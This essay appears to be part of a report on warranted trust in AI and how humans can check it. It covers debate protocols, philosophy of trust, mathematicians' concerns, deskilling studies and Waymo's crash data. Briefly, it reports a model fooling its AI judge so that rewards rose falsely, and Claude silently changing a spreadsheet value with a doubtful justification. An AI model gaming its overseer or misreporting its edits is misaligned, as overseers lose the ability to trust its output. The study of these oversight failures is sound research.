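The judge in a debate needs to know more than the last small fact, even though the human's part looks tiny in theory. When Alice counts primes, for example, the judge has to know that the counts for the two halves must add up to the total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define cross-examination so that everyone already knows which inputs each step of the computation should use and how to combine them.

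Medicine has no such agreed structure. Suppose a debate about ibuprofen narrows to whether a certain trial excluded patients over 75. Anyone who can read can check that. But deciding whether the exclusion matters for a 60-year-old woman who takes warfarin requires knowledge of pharmacology. Alice and Bob could debate that too, but eventually the judge has to accept or reject some step based on her own beliefs about drugs. Chen and colleagues leave a similar problem open. In their model, the verifier has a description of the task but is too weak to carry it out, and they ask whether people could verify tasks they don't know how to do at all.

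How much work an AI critic leaves for people depends on the field. A person can check a critic's claim that a program fails on a certain input by running the program, but she may have no quick way to check a claim that a drug warning overlooks a kidney condition. Random checks like those for the legal contract require fewer expert judgements, but each judgement still needs somebody who can make it correctly.

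An AI judge could do the daily checking, leaving people only to test whether it still judges well. But Kenton and colleagues could tell that their model was fooling its judge only because they had the right answers. Without those answers, they would have seen rewards go up and might have concluded that the model was improving.

Many people could still look up a software version or run a test after most specialists had gone. In programming and parts of mathematics, checking may require little human skill beyond that. But following an argument is a general skill that people could also lose if they handed most of their reasoning to AI. Even now, only 30% of the people in Liu and colleagues' study could tell which side had used a rhetorical trick. In medicine, AI critics could let a few pharmacologists check far more answers, but those pharmacologists would still have to settle disputes that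 nobody else could judge.

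## The view that warranted trust is the wrong goal

Some people would reject warranted trust as a goal even if AI critics caught every wrong answer about drugs. Several philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine. Many mathematicians want understanding, which a trusted answer doesn't give them. An old tradition in political thought holds that people who depend on a power they can't challenge are less free, even if it treats them well.

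### Can anyone trust a machine?

In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) describes trust as reliance on another person's good will. Someone who trusts gives another person the chance to harm her and expects him not to take it. Relying on a person's habits is different. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbors used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People can also rely on others' fear. After a poisoning at the local shop, customers may have to keep buying food there. They can rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust the other shoppers.

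*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) uses this distinction to criticize a group of experts appointed by the European Commission, who wanted people to trust AI itself as well as the people behind it. When we trust someone to do something, Ryan says, we are confident they will do it, think they are competent, and are vulnerable if they fail. An AI can meet these conditions. But we also expect the person to act out of good will or because they owe it to us, and we may feel betrayed if they fail. Ryan argues that an AI cannot care that anyone is counting on it and cannot take the blame, so it can only disappoint us, as a broken elevator does.

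Some theorists think a rational prediction of good performance is enough for trust, but Ryan calls this mere reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff don't trust him, even if they find him reliable.

Ryan wrote about narrow AI, built for limited tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. Today's chatbots are far more general, but generality alone doesn't give them feelings or make them answerable for what they do, so defenders of warranted trust still have to answer his argument.

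Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She defines trust as a relationship between peers, which excludes software. She also thinks we don't need to trust AI, because developers can build it so that people can hold them to account. They can log who wrote the code and which data they used, test the system before release and monitor it afterwards. She wrote in 2018 that after every fatal crash of a driverless car, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. Bryson warns that an AI with legal personhood would be "the ultimate shell company", and both she and Ryan worry that calling an AI trustworthy lets companies shift the blame onto it.

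Defenders of warranted trust can accept all this and say "reliance", as Ryan would, where they now say "trust". Their standard would then be that people should rely on an AI only as far as the evidence shows it to be reliable, and rely on it less if it gets worse. This would not change what the pharmacist in Alder does.

Bryson's alternative also needs the pharmacist, because finding the mistake in a log of how an AI arrived at its advice on ibuprofen takes expertise, unlike seeing that a car has crashed.

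Restating the standard does leave out part of what people get from trust. Baier points out that trusted people have discretion. If you tell a friend your troubles, you leave her to judge what would help and what would be meddling. That discretion has limits, and a babysitter who paints the nursery purple has overstepped, even if he meant well. A record of correct answers is poor evidence of how an AI would use such discretion. It also gives the woman on warfarin no standing to say that the AI has wronged her, so she can complain only to the company.

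Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, deny that machines fall short in this way. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that anything with a function has something it ought to do. A heart ought to pump blood, and a diagnostic AI ought to diagnose. In an example they take from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, a colleague brings spare sandwiches to work every day. You can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but you have no right to feel betrayed if he doesn't, because he never owed you any. They think we can expect more than that of an AI, because its function sets norms for it.

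Much then depends on what the function is. J. Adam Carter objects that YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching, might perform that function perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that it would then be trustworthy only at keeping people watching. By the same reasoning, a health chatbot designed to keep users coming back could be entirely trustworthy at that and still tell the woman whatever pleased her.

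The dispute shows where trust in Baier's sense still matters, though it doesn't decide whether the standard works. People in Alder need the pharmacist to warn them even if the AI company offers her money to keep quiet, and they depend on her good will because they can't check her work any more than they can check the AI's. Fei Song, another critic of Kelp and Simion, suggests that we can trust a whole network of people and machines if the people in it have good will and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat some groups unjustly even when every part of it works as it should.

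### Understanding as the goal

The woman on warfarin now knows that she shouldn't take ibuprofen, but a true belief taken on trust settles only that question. Understanding the reason would also help her with questions she hasn't asked yet. If she knew that ibuprofen interferes with clotting in a different way from warfarin and can make the stomach bleed, she could guess that aspirin, a similar drug, was a bad idea too.

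On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics, but hold that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. More than 7,200 people had signed the statement by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

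The proxy used to work because a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, ideally until a textbook could present them to undergraduates. They also gave students problems mainly to build the students' skills. An AI can produce the solution without any of this. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster "could destroy fertile ground", and that mathematicians would no longer pass ideas on to one another. William Thurston expressed the same view of the goal in 1994, when he wrote that mathematicians produce "human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026).

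In December 2026, Woit wrote in *The Singularity* that AI results on several more famous problems had come out within days of each other, mostly as huge amounts of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. People can't read this code, so almost everyone has to wait for those with the best AI agents to make it readable. One mathematician announced results on a long list of problems in number theory and felt as if he were meeting the integers for the first time. He said that the key had been to find the right definition, but Woit couldn't find that definition in the announcement.

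A computer-checked proof gives mathematicians excellent reason to believe a theorem, so it raises few concerns by the standard of warranted trust. But if the medallists are right about the goal of mathematics, the field could fully meet that standard and still fail to achieve its purpose. They are therefore rejecting warranted trust as the goal for research mathematics.

An obvious reply is that most people never understood most of what they believed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, extends this to mathematicians in a response published by Proofs and Prompts. He says they routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, and no individual can absorb the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He adds that finding longitude at sea was once a great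 scientific problem, and nobody is sorry that GPS now does it for people with no expertise.

Nguyen's reply is a good answer to the view that each person must understand everything. It is weaker against the medallists, who care about what mathematicians understand collectively. Nobody could understand the whole classification, but people wrote each part of it and could explain that part to others. Similarly, engineers know how GPS works even though drivers don't. If nobody can read an AI's proof, no mathematician can explain it to the others.

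Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, explains in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that he disagrees with the signatories about the goal. He says that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others have it the other way round, and many fall in between. He doesn't want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong.

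He does agree that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he noticed a pattern in the differences between successive powers. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, which in turn differ by 2, and higher powers also reach a constant if you keep taking differences. This helped him understand polynomials when he later studied them at school. If an AI had simply given him the proof, he would not have made the attempt.

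Mathematicians might still gain understanding from AI proofs if someone rewarded them for it. M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent in Proofs and Prompts, agrees with the medallists about the goal but complains that universities and journals have long rewarded output by counting papers and citations. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, wants mathematicians to define what makes a good "motivated explanation" and to give new ones the kind of academic credit they have given proofs of open problems.

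In medicine, the objection is a reason to add to the standard of warranted trust, not to replace it. A correct warning will help a patient who wants to avoid a bleed, even if nobody explains it. But in one respect, a loss of human understanding would do more harm in medicine than in mathematics. A computer can check a mathematical proof that nobody understands, whereas checking advice on a new drug requires people who understand pharmacology.

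### Freedom and the power to object

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and never interferes with him, because this good treatment depends on the master's continued willingness to give it. On Pettit's account, freedom is non-domination, which means that nobody else has the power to interfere in your choices whenever they please.

Suppose Alder's AI is almost always right, but the town's last pharmacist has retired. A drugmaker could pay the company that runs the AI to have it favor a certain painkiller, and nobody in town could tell. If Pettit is right, people in Alder are at the company's mercy even if it has no intention of accepting such a deal, and making the AI more accurate would not change that.

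In Pettit's theory only agents can dominate, so a drought can ruin a farmer without dominating him. If the AI is just a tool, the company dominates its users. An AI that pursued goals of its own might count as a master itself. The woman can be dominated even though nobody forces her to ask the AI about ibuprofen, because once there are no pharmacists left to ask, her only alternative is to guess.

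Trust in Alder is no longer responsive in this example, so the arrangement would also fail the standard of warranted trust. The two ideals differ when people can check the AI but can't act on what they find. Suppose a new pharmacist finds that the advice has become worse. Trust falls, as it should. But if one company runs every drug service in the country, and no court or regulator will hear a complaint, people know they are getting bad advice and have nowhere else to go. Baier describes people in this position, who cannot get what they value out of the hands of the powerful and have to act as if they trusted them. Pettit's objection therefore adds the requirement that people have the power to act on evidence about the AI, as well as the evidence itself.

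Baier also proposes a moral test for trust between unequal parties. A trust relationship is bad to the extent that either side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about the reliance. A wife who realizes that her husband is counting on her fear of his anger has a reason to find ways around it. An AI company that kept its users only because they couldn't see its mistakes would fail the test, since they would probably leave if they found out. The relationship is rotten when one side uses the other's ignorance to cover up breaches of trust, but ignorance alone is not a failure. Baier thinks people can properly trust intelligence officers while aware that those officers rely on their not knowing certain things, and a patient doesn't mind that her doctor knows more than she does.

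Pettit himself thinks a government can have power over people without dominating them, if they can effectively contest what it does. The same might be true of AI. The woman couldn't win an argument about pharmacology with the AI, but she could take her case to a regulator or a court. Bryson notes that societies have held banks and governments accountable for centuries, even though the human brains inside them are far more inscrutable than any system people build on purpose.

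Some of this would work without experts. A judge who knows no medicine can still find that a company took a drugmaker's money, changed its model without telling anyone, or deleted its logs. A law could also give users the right to take their records to a competitor. But if the woman complains that the advice was wrong, somebody has to decide whether it was. If the court asks another AI, she may again depend on a power she can't check. She also needs to believe the people who decide her case. An essay in Noema questions whether regulation can cure today's suspicion of experts, because people who suspect experts would soon suspect regulators too.

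### Making AI trustworthy before asking for trust

Kelp and Simion want to call AI trustworthy partly for a practical reason. They say AI is much better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and that patients who don't trust it may refuse to rely on it. They hope a better account of trustworthiness will help persuade people.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill is wary of campaigns to increase trust. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life", she says in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk for an event at the British Parliament. Her example is the people who trusted too much and gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else. In a passage that Ryan quotes, she observes that deceivers can attract trust and honest people can fail to get it. The amount of trust in a society is therefore a poor guide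 to whether that trust is well placed.

O'Neill's aim is close to warranted trust. If the aim were simply more trust, Birch would count as a success, since everyone there is confident in the AI. O'Neill's standard requires the company to make the AI reliable first, and then to give people evidence they can use to judge it. The woman on warfarin, for example, could use a notice saying that an independent pharmacist tested this version of the AI last week and found no errors in 50 answers, provided she had reason to believe the pharmacist.

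Such notices could go wrong in a way that O'Neill has seen in universities. The public tried to hold universities to account with metrics, which "sound wonderful but create perverse incentives", as she puts it in Times Higher Education's *Onora O’Neill* (2020). An AI company that depends on a published score has a similar reason to train for the score. Training for it would be harder if a pharmacist who didn't depend on the AI wrote new questions every week.

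## Whether people are losing the ability to check AI

Alder could lose its check on the AI through either kind of deskilling, or because the pharmacist keeps her skill but stops reading the answers closely. A lapse in attention is much easier to reverse than a gap in training. A skilled checker can start reading closely again the next day, but a profession that has trained nobody for ten years will need years to catch up.

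### Experts who lose skill

The best-known evidence that AI weakens experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centers introduced such a system in late 2021, in a trial that used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after, to see how well doctors performed alone once they had been exposed to AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had about 28 years of experience on average.

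Before these doctors began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Budzyń and colleagues measured how well doctors find adenomas, which is not quite the same as how well they check an AI. But when the AI fails to mark an adenoma, the two skills are the same, because the doctor can catch the mistake only by spotting the adenoma herself. The results are weaker evidence about false alarms, where the AI has already shown her where to look.

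With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced and 22.4% without AI afterward. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomized trials may have overestimated AI's usefulness because they compared it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

Other factors could explain the fall. The share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma depends partly on how many patients have one, and the two groups differed. The second group was slightly younger, which should lower the figure, and included more men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but the records lacked the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, so other differences may remain. The fall was also largest at the two centers that started with the highest figures, and an unusually high three-month figure would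 tend to be followed by a more ordinary one even without AI.

The centers' workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382, counting those done with and without AI. Poland had suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the extra work might have caused the drop (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Busier doctors could miss more adenomas whether or not they had used AI.

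It is also unclear how much harm the missed adenomas would have done. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost identical in the two periods, so it is possible that doctors were mostly missing less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that a real change could have gone undetected in the study.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill through using AI. The closest thing to a replication, a Norwegian study, had contrary results. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, because doctors can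 judge size without waiting for laboratory results.

The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. Chance could easily explain the difference between before and after in both groups, so Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the AI had no lasting effect on skill.

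The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last stages, and normal improvement could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues mention a study by Okumura and others in which doctors' unaided performance held steady over three years, but improvement with practice could have hidden a loss there too.

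The timing also differed, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect may be real but temporary, fading once the AI has gone. That would be less reassuring for Alder than for a hospital whose AI breaks down for a year, because Alder's pharmacist, like the Polish doctors, works where AI is still in use and has to check it.

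Budzyń and colleagues' explanation of their result is consistent with a temporary effect. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. After 28 years of finding adenomas, doctors are unlikely to forget within three months what one looks like, but they could get into the habit of waiting for a box to appear on the screen. If so, the Polish doctors could still check but had started doing it less carefully.

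### Beginners who never acquire skill

Unlike a doctor who can recover an old habit of attention, a beginner has not yet formed one. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 software developers learned to use Trio, an unfamiliar library of ready-made code for the programming language Python. Some could use an AI assistant for the coding tasks, while the others had to write the code by hand. All of them then took a quiz.

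The developers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. According to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers worked, the AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code doesn't work). This is worrying because debugging is the part of programming closest to checking an AI's code. People who let an AI write their first programs with a new library may be least prepared to notice when the AI misuses it.

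However, the quiz tested working programmers on a single library, Trio, that was new to them. It didn't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work. Earlier evidence on beginners was more encouraging. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who learned with Codex, an early code generator, solved more of their practice tasks correctly and did no worse than others when they had to program without it a week later. But Codex wrote short pieces of code, and a beginner using one of today's AI agents may have much less left to do.

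AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) compares trials that tested people's unaided ability after they had used AI. Ability improved in some trials and declined in others. The clearest contrast is in a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better than the students without AI on practice problems and about as well on the exam.

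In other trials, people given AI gained skill rather than merely avoiding harm. Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 students an AI assistant, then tested everyone under supervision without it. Those given the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st, and most of this advantage remained a week later. Kumar and colleagues had 968 adults practice responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and advised them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

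Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six Polish doctors who had finished colonoscopy training and begun to work independently. Those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. With only six doctors, one gifted trainee could account for much of the difference.

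Learners seem to do well when the AI explains, hints or criticizes, and badly when it gives them answers. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains went mainly to students who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they had to work alone. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar split in their recordings of programmers' screens. But participants in both studies chose how to use the AI. The students who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with, and might have learned more from a textbook too.

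A good AI tutor also helps only the people who want a tutor. Fan cites an analysis of about 575,000 student conversations with Anthropic's assistant. Nearly half were "direct", meaning the student gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. Some of those students may have been formatting a bibliography, but others may have been skipping the work that would have taught them to judge the answer.

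Competitive programming shows what this might look like over several years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers practice and compete. For most users, practice records that more strongly suggested reliance on AI went with slower growth in skill. There was no such link among users who had been on teams for two elite contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the International Collegiate Programming Contest. Among people who started in the AI era and reached the collegiate contest, those who had shifted further toward AI-reliant practice did better without AI.

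Programmers have to qualify for the elite contests without AI, so anyone who had used AI to avoid learning would probably have failed to qualify. The elite group therefore contains mostly people for whom AI had worked well, and its results don't show that talented people can use AI safely. The researchers interpret their results in much the same way. For a society that wants to keep people who can check AI, the useful finding is that a test without AI can apparently distinguish those who benefited from AI from those who used it to avoid learning, even though their AI-assisted work may look the same.

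Catalini and colleagues argue that most expertise comes from years of paid work, so fewer jobs for beginners could mean fewer experts later. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026). Fan cites other research in which firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff.

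Canadian evidence casts doubt on AI as the cause. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young Canadians also had more trouble getting hired in jobs that have little to do with AI, which suggests that something else was holding employers back. The Canadian finding and the earlier one could both be true, since the countries differ and a gap in employment is not the same as a fall in hiring. Still, the Canadian result shows why a drop in junior jobs alone is weak evidence that AI is the cause.

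Even if AI caused the whole gap, the number of checkers would fall slowly. Suppose a profession takes in 100 beginners a year and each works for 40 years, so it has 4,000 members. If it starts taking in 81 a year instead, it will still have 3,810 members after ten years, a drop of less than 5%. The full 19% drop would take 40 years. The profession could still check a great deal of AI work if its recruits learned the job, so their number may matter less than what work they do each day, which employment figures don't record.

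### People who could check but don't

Expertise helps only if people use it. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent on a task the company had once given applicants for data science jobs. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, a trap that the instructions pointed out.

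An unsupervised AI agent tends to make up a stand-in for missing information and then predict the stand-in from the same data it used to make it. For example, if it has no record of who left, it might count anyone who sends few emails as having left, and then "predict" departures from the number of emails each person sends. The model will appear to be right more than 90% of the time, but you will learn nothing from it about who really leaves.

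Fifteen of the 20 participants built a working model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. None of the 11 people noticed it. They were seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts who had built a model. Two participants had the AI check its own work, by having agents criticize each other or by asking whether everything required was there. Both submitted complete reports but missed the flaw.

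The experts did understand more. They averaged 51% when asked how the model worked, compared with 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them, a senior data scientist, had split the work among several agents and ran out of time before he could look at the results. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code", he said, adding that this was how he usually worked. He probably could have found the flaw, since two other data scientists in the study recognized it.

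Understanding the work took time. Participants who understood their work well completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the rest, so a manager who saw only the finished reports would have preferred the people who understood least. The half-hour limit made this worse, since the job applicants originally given the task had several days, but a lot of real work also has short deadlines.

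Ma and colleagues also asked participants beforehand how much they trusted AI with this kind of work. People with more trust were more confident in the result, but their work was no better. Among these 20 people, confidence was a poor guide to whether the AI had done a good job. The sample is too small to show that this holds in general, and participants rated their own expertise.

AI is not always the cause of poor checking. The same people later reviewed a flawed analysis without it. About 70% spotted that the analysis had wrongly excluded a group of employees, which they could see from the text. Nobody spotted that it described a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, as a real negative relationship. To catch that, they had to compare the text with the numbers above it. Most professionals may never have done this routinely, so a low rate of checking today doesn't prove that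 the rate has fallen.

Some AI tools try to force people to check. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) present one they built to help researchers write systematic reviews, which use a fixed method to gather all the studies on a question. It will not continue until the user has approved the search, the choice of papers and the final report. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how much they trusted its summaries without further human checking. Twenty-two (35%) gave 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral and 19 had little trust.

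High trust was reported by 30% of researchers and 43.5% of the other participants, but with so few people, that difference could easily be chance. The study could reliably have detected only a large difference, so it doesn't show that the two groups trust AI equally either. Islam and colleagues also didn't measure whether the summaries were accurate or whether anyone skipped a check. If the summaries were excellent, the 22 trusting people may have been right. Their answers mainly show that an approval button does not make people feel that they need to check, and a user of this tool could satisfy each requirement with one click.

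Following a link takes no expertise, yet few people seem to do it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to a source. Many of them may only want a simple fact, such as a film's release date, but citations protect people only if somebody follows them. One careful reader can correct a Wikipedia article for everyone, but when a chatbot writes an answer for one person, nobody else is there to notice a mistake.

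People who know a field well can be much more careful. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam and Choi, 2026) describes 15 researchers who thought aloud while using AI to explore the literature. They judged the AI's output by what they already knew. One compared the error bars and number of data points in a plot with those in her own earlier projects. Another looked for authors she recognized as important in her field. Eight of the 15 rechecked names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes more than once.

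Many of these researchers had started their doctorates before AI tools were common and had learned to do the work without them, so they had something to compare the AI with. A professor in the study worried that students would not know whether a piece of information applied to their problem. A student who has read only AI summaries of a subject can still check that a paper exists, but she may not realize that it is the wrong paper. Because the study shows how people check AI after learning a field without it, it can't show how the next generation will do so.

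*Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (Grossman and Hsu, 2026) gives an example of how much a checker may need to know. Grossman and Hsu had Anthropic's AI model, Claude, build spreadsheets for five business problems they already knew how to solve. The spreadsheets were excellent, but in one, Claude had changed a number in the data, with a tiny effect on the answer. When they asked why, Claude replied that the change made the calculation more stable.

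Grossman is an expert in this kind of calculation and didn't believe the explanation, though he and Hsu admit that disproving it might take a whole research paper. They think someone without his training might have accepted it and felt they had learned something. They also found the altered number because they had correct solutions to compare with. A beginner at a company would have had no solution to check against and no reason to doubt the explanation.

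### What the studies leave unmeasured

None of this evidence shows whether a whole field is losing its capacity to check AI. Fan explains why even the simpler question, whether AI use is making people less skilled, is still open. The quantity that matters is

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

where K₀ is what a person can do alone at the start and K₁ is what they can do alone after a period of using AI. K₁ should include what they still remember later and how they cope with unfamiliar problems. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but the records show what people produced with AI and not what they could have done without it. Experiments do measure K₀ and K₁, but for at most about a thousand people at a time, mostly students, in one setting.

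A person's finished work cannot replace this measurement. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning website. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve for them. Their scores rose on tests they took unsupervised and fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. Anyone who saw only the unsupervised scores would have thought the students were learning more. An employer who judges young pharmacists by their AI-assisted work could make the same mistake.

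This website is unusual because it had built-in supervised tests. Fan and colleagues in education have less evidence elsewhere. Fan reanalyzed data on 181 university students and found that they scored much higher on assignments, for which they could use AI, than on supervised exams. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and pressure, so the gap might have existed before AI.

The number of an AI's errors that a field catches depends on three unknowns: how many people can check, how many answers each of them looks at, and what share of the errors in those answers they notice. Suppose that over 20 years the number of checkers falls by 10%, each looks at half as many answers, and each notices 20% fewer of the errors. If the AI makes errors equally often, the field will then catch only 36% as many as before, although none of these changes would look like a collapse on its own.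 Better tools could increase the number caught by letting each person look at ten times as many answers.

Each of the studies above measures one part of the problem for a few people. The employment figures track the number of beginners, the colonoscopy studies measure how much experts notice, and the studies of trust measure how willing people are to look. The results can't be meaningfully multiplied into an overall estimate because they come from different professions and countries. The studies also mostly test whether people can do a task themselves, but someone who can no longer write a program from scratch might still be good at finding the bug in one.

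Researchers could find out whether pharmacists as a group are losing the ability to check AI by giving a random sample of them the same kind of test every few years, with known AI errors hidden among correct answers. They would also need to record how often pharmacists check AI advice at work. None of the studies described here did this. Fan expects even a study of students' unaided learning to need thousands of participants, because the effects of everyday AI use are probably smaller than those in experiments. A study of pharmacists would also have to last until people who trained with AI had replaced those who trained without it.

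## What can be learned from results and from machine-checked proofs

If Alder lost its pharmacist, people there could still see what happened to those who took the AI's advice. They may not need to know pharmacology to see that patients are getting worse, just as they don't need to know engineering to see that a car has crashed. If so, they could adjust their trust in the AI from results alone, and the loss of people who can check its advice would matter less.

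People learn more from a result when it comes quickly and they can tell what caused it. A driver who follows a navigation app onto a closed road finds the barrier within minutes and knows the app sent her there. But if an AI wrongly tells a woman on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe, she will probably take a few tablets, feel fine and trust the AI more than before. If she does bleed, she may not blame the tablets, because warfarin can cause bleeding on its own.

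### Waymo's crash record

Results are easier to learn from with driverless cars because a crash usually follows within seconds of the decision that caused it, the people involved can hardly miss it, and human drivers on the same streets provide a comparison. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for those cars, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%.

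A passenger who knows nothing about the software can reasonably trust the car on this evidence. She could also adjust her trust fairly quickly if the cars got worse. If their rate of injury crashes doubled overnight, someone watching the figures would have roughly an 80% chance of noticing after about 15 million more miles, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing had changed. Waymo's cars had covered just over 220 million miles by March, according to Quartz (2026), so they were driving about 4 million miles a week that spring, and four weeks of crash reports would be enough to give that chance of noticing.

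Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the answer. But American regulators require it to report its crashes, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did the study, using data from 2021 to 2024, and Austin was the only one of four cities where Waymo had the higher rate (Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026)). Waymo's own, later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. Both findings could be right, because they cover different years and kinds of crash. Still, the average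 for all four cities could have misled a passenger in Austin in 2024.

Anyone can see a crash, but comparing crash rates fairly takes expertise in statistics. Waymo describes an easy mistake. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company that counts its own cars' crashes gets the once-in-100-miles rate, and comparing it with the number of crashes per mile in police statistics makes the company look twice as dangerous as it is. Waymo also raises the human crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by one estimate, nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%.

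Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths, the overall comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also combines crashes from many versions of its software, because splitting them up would leave too few in each group. Most of the miles behind the 82% may have been driven by software that the cars no longer use. Waymo tests every new version before release, but passengers can't see those tests.

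### How many cases it takes

The results of most advice are harder to read than a crash. Suppose a tester knows from a long record that an AI gives wrong advice 2% of the time, and she wants to notice if the rate rises to 5%. A standard formula gives the number of cases she needs:

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

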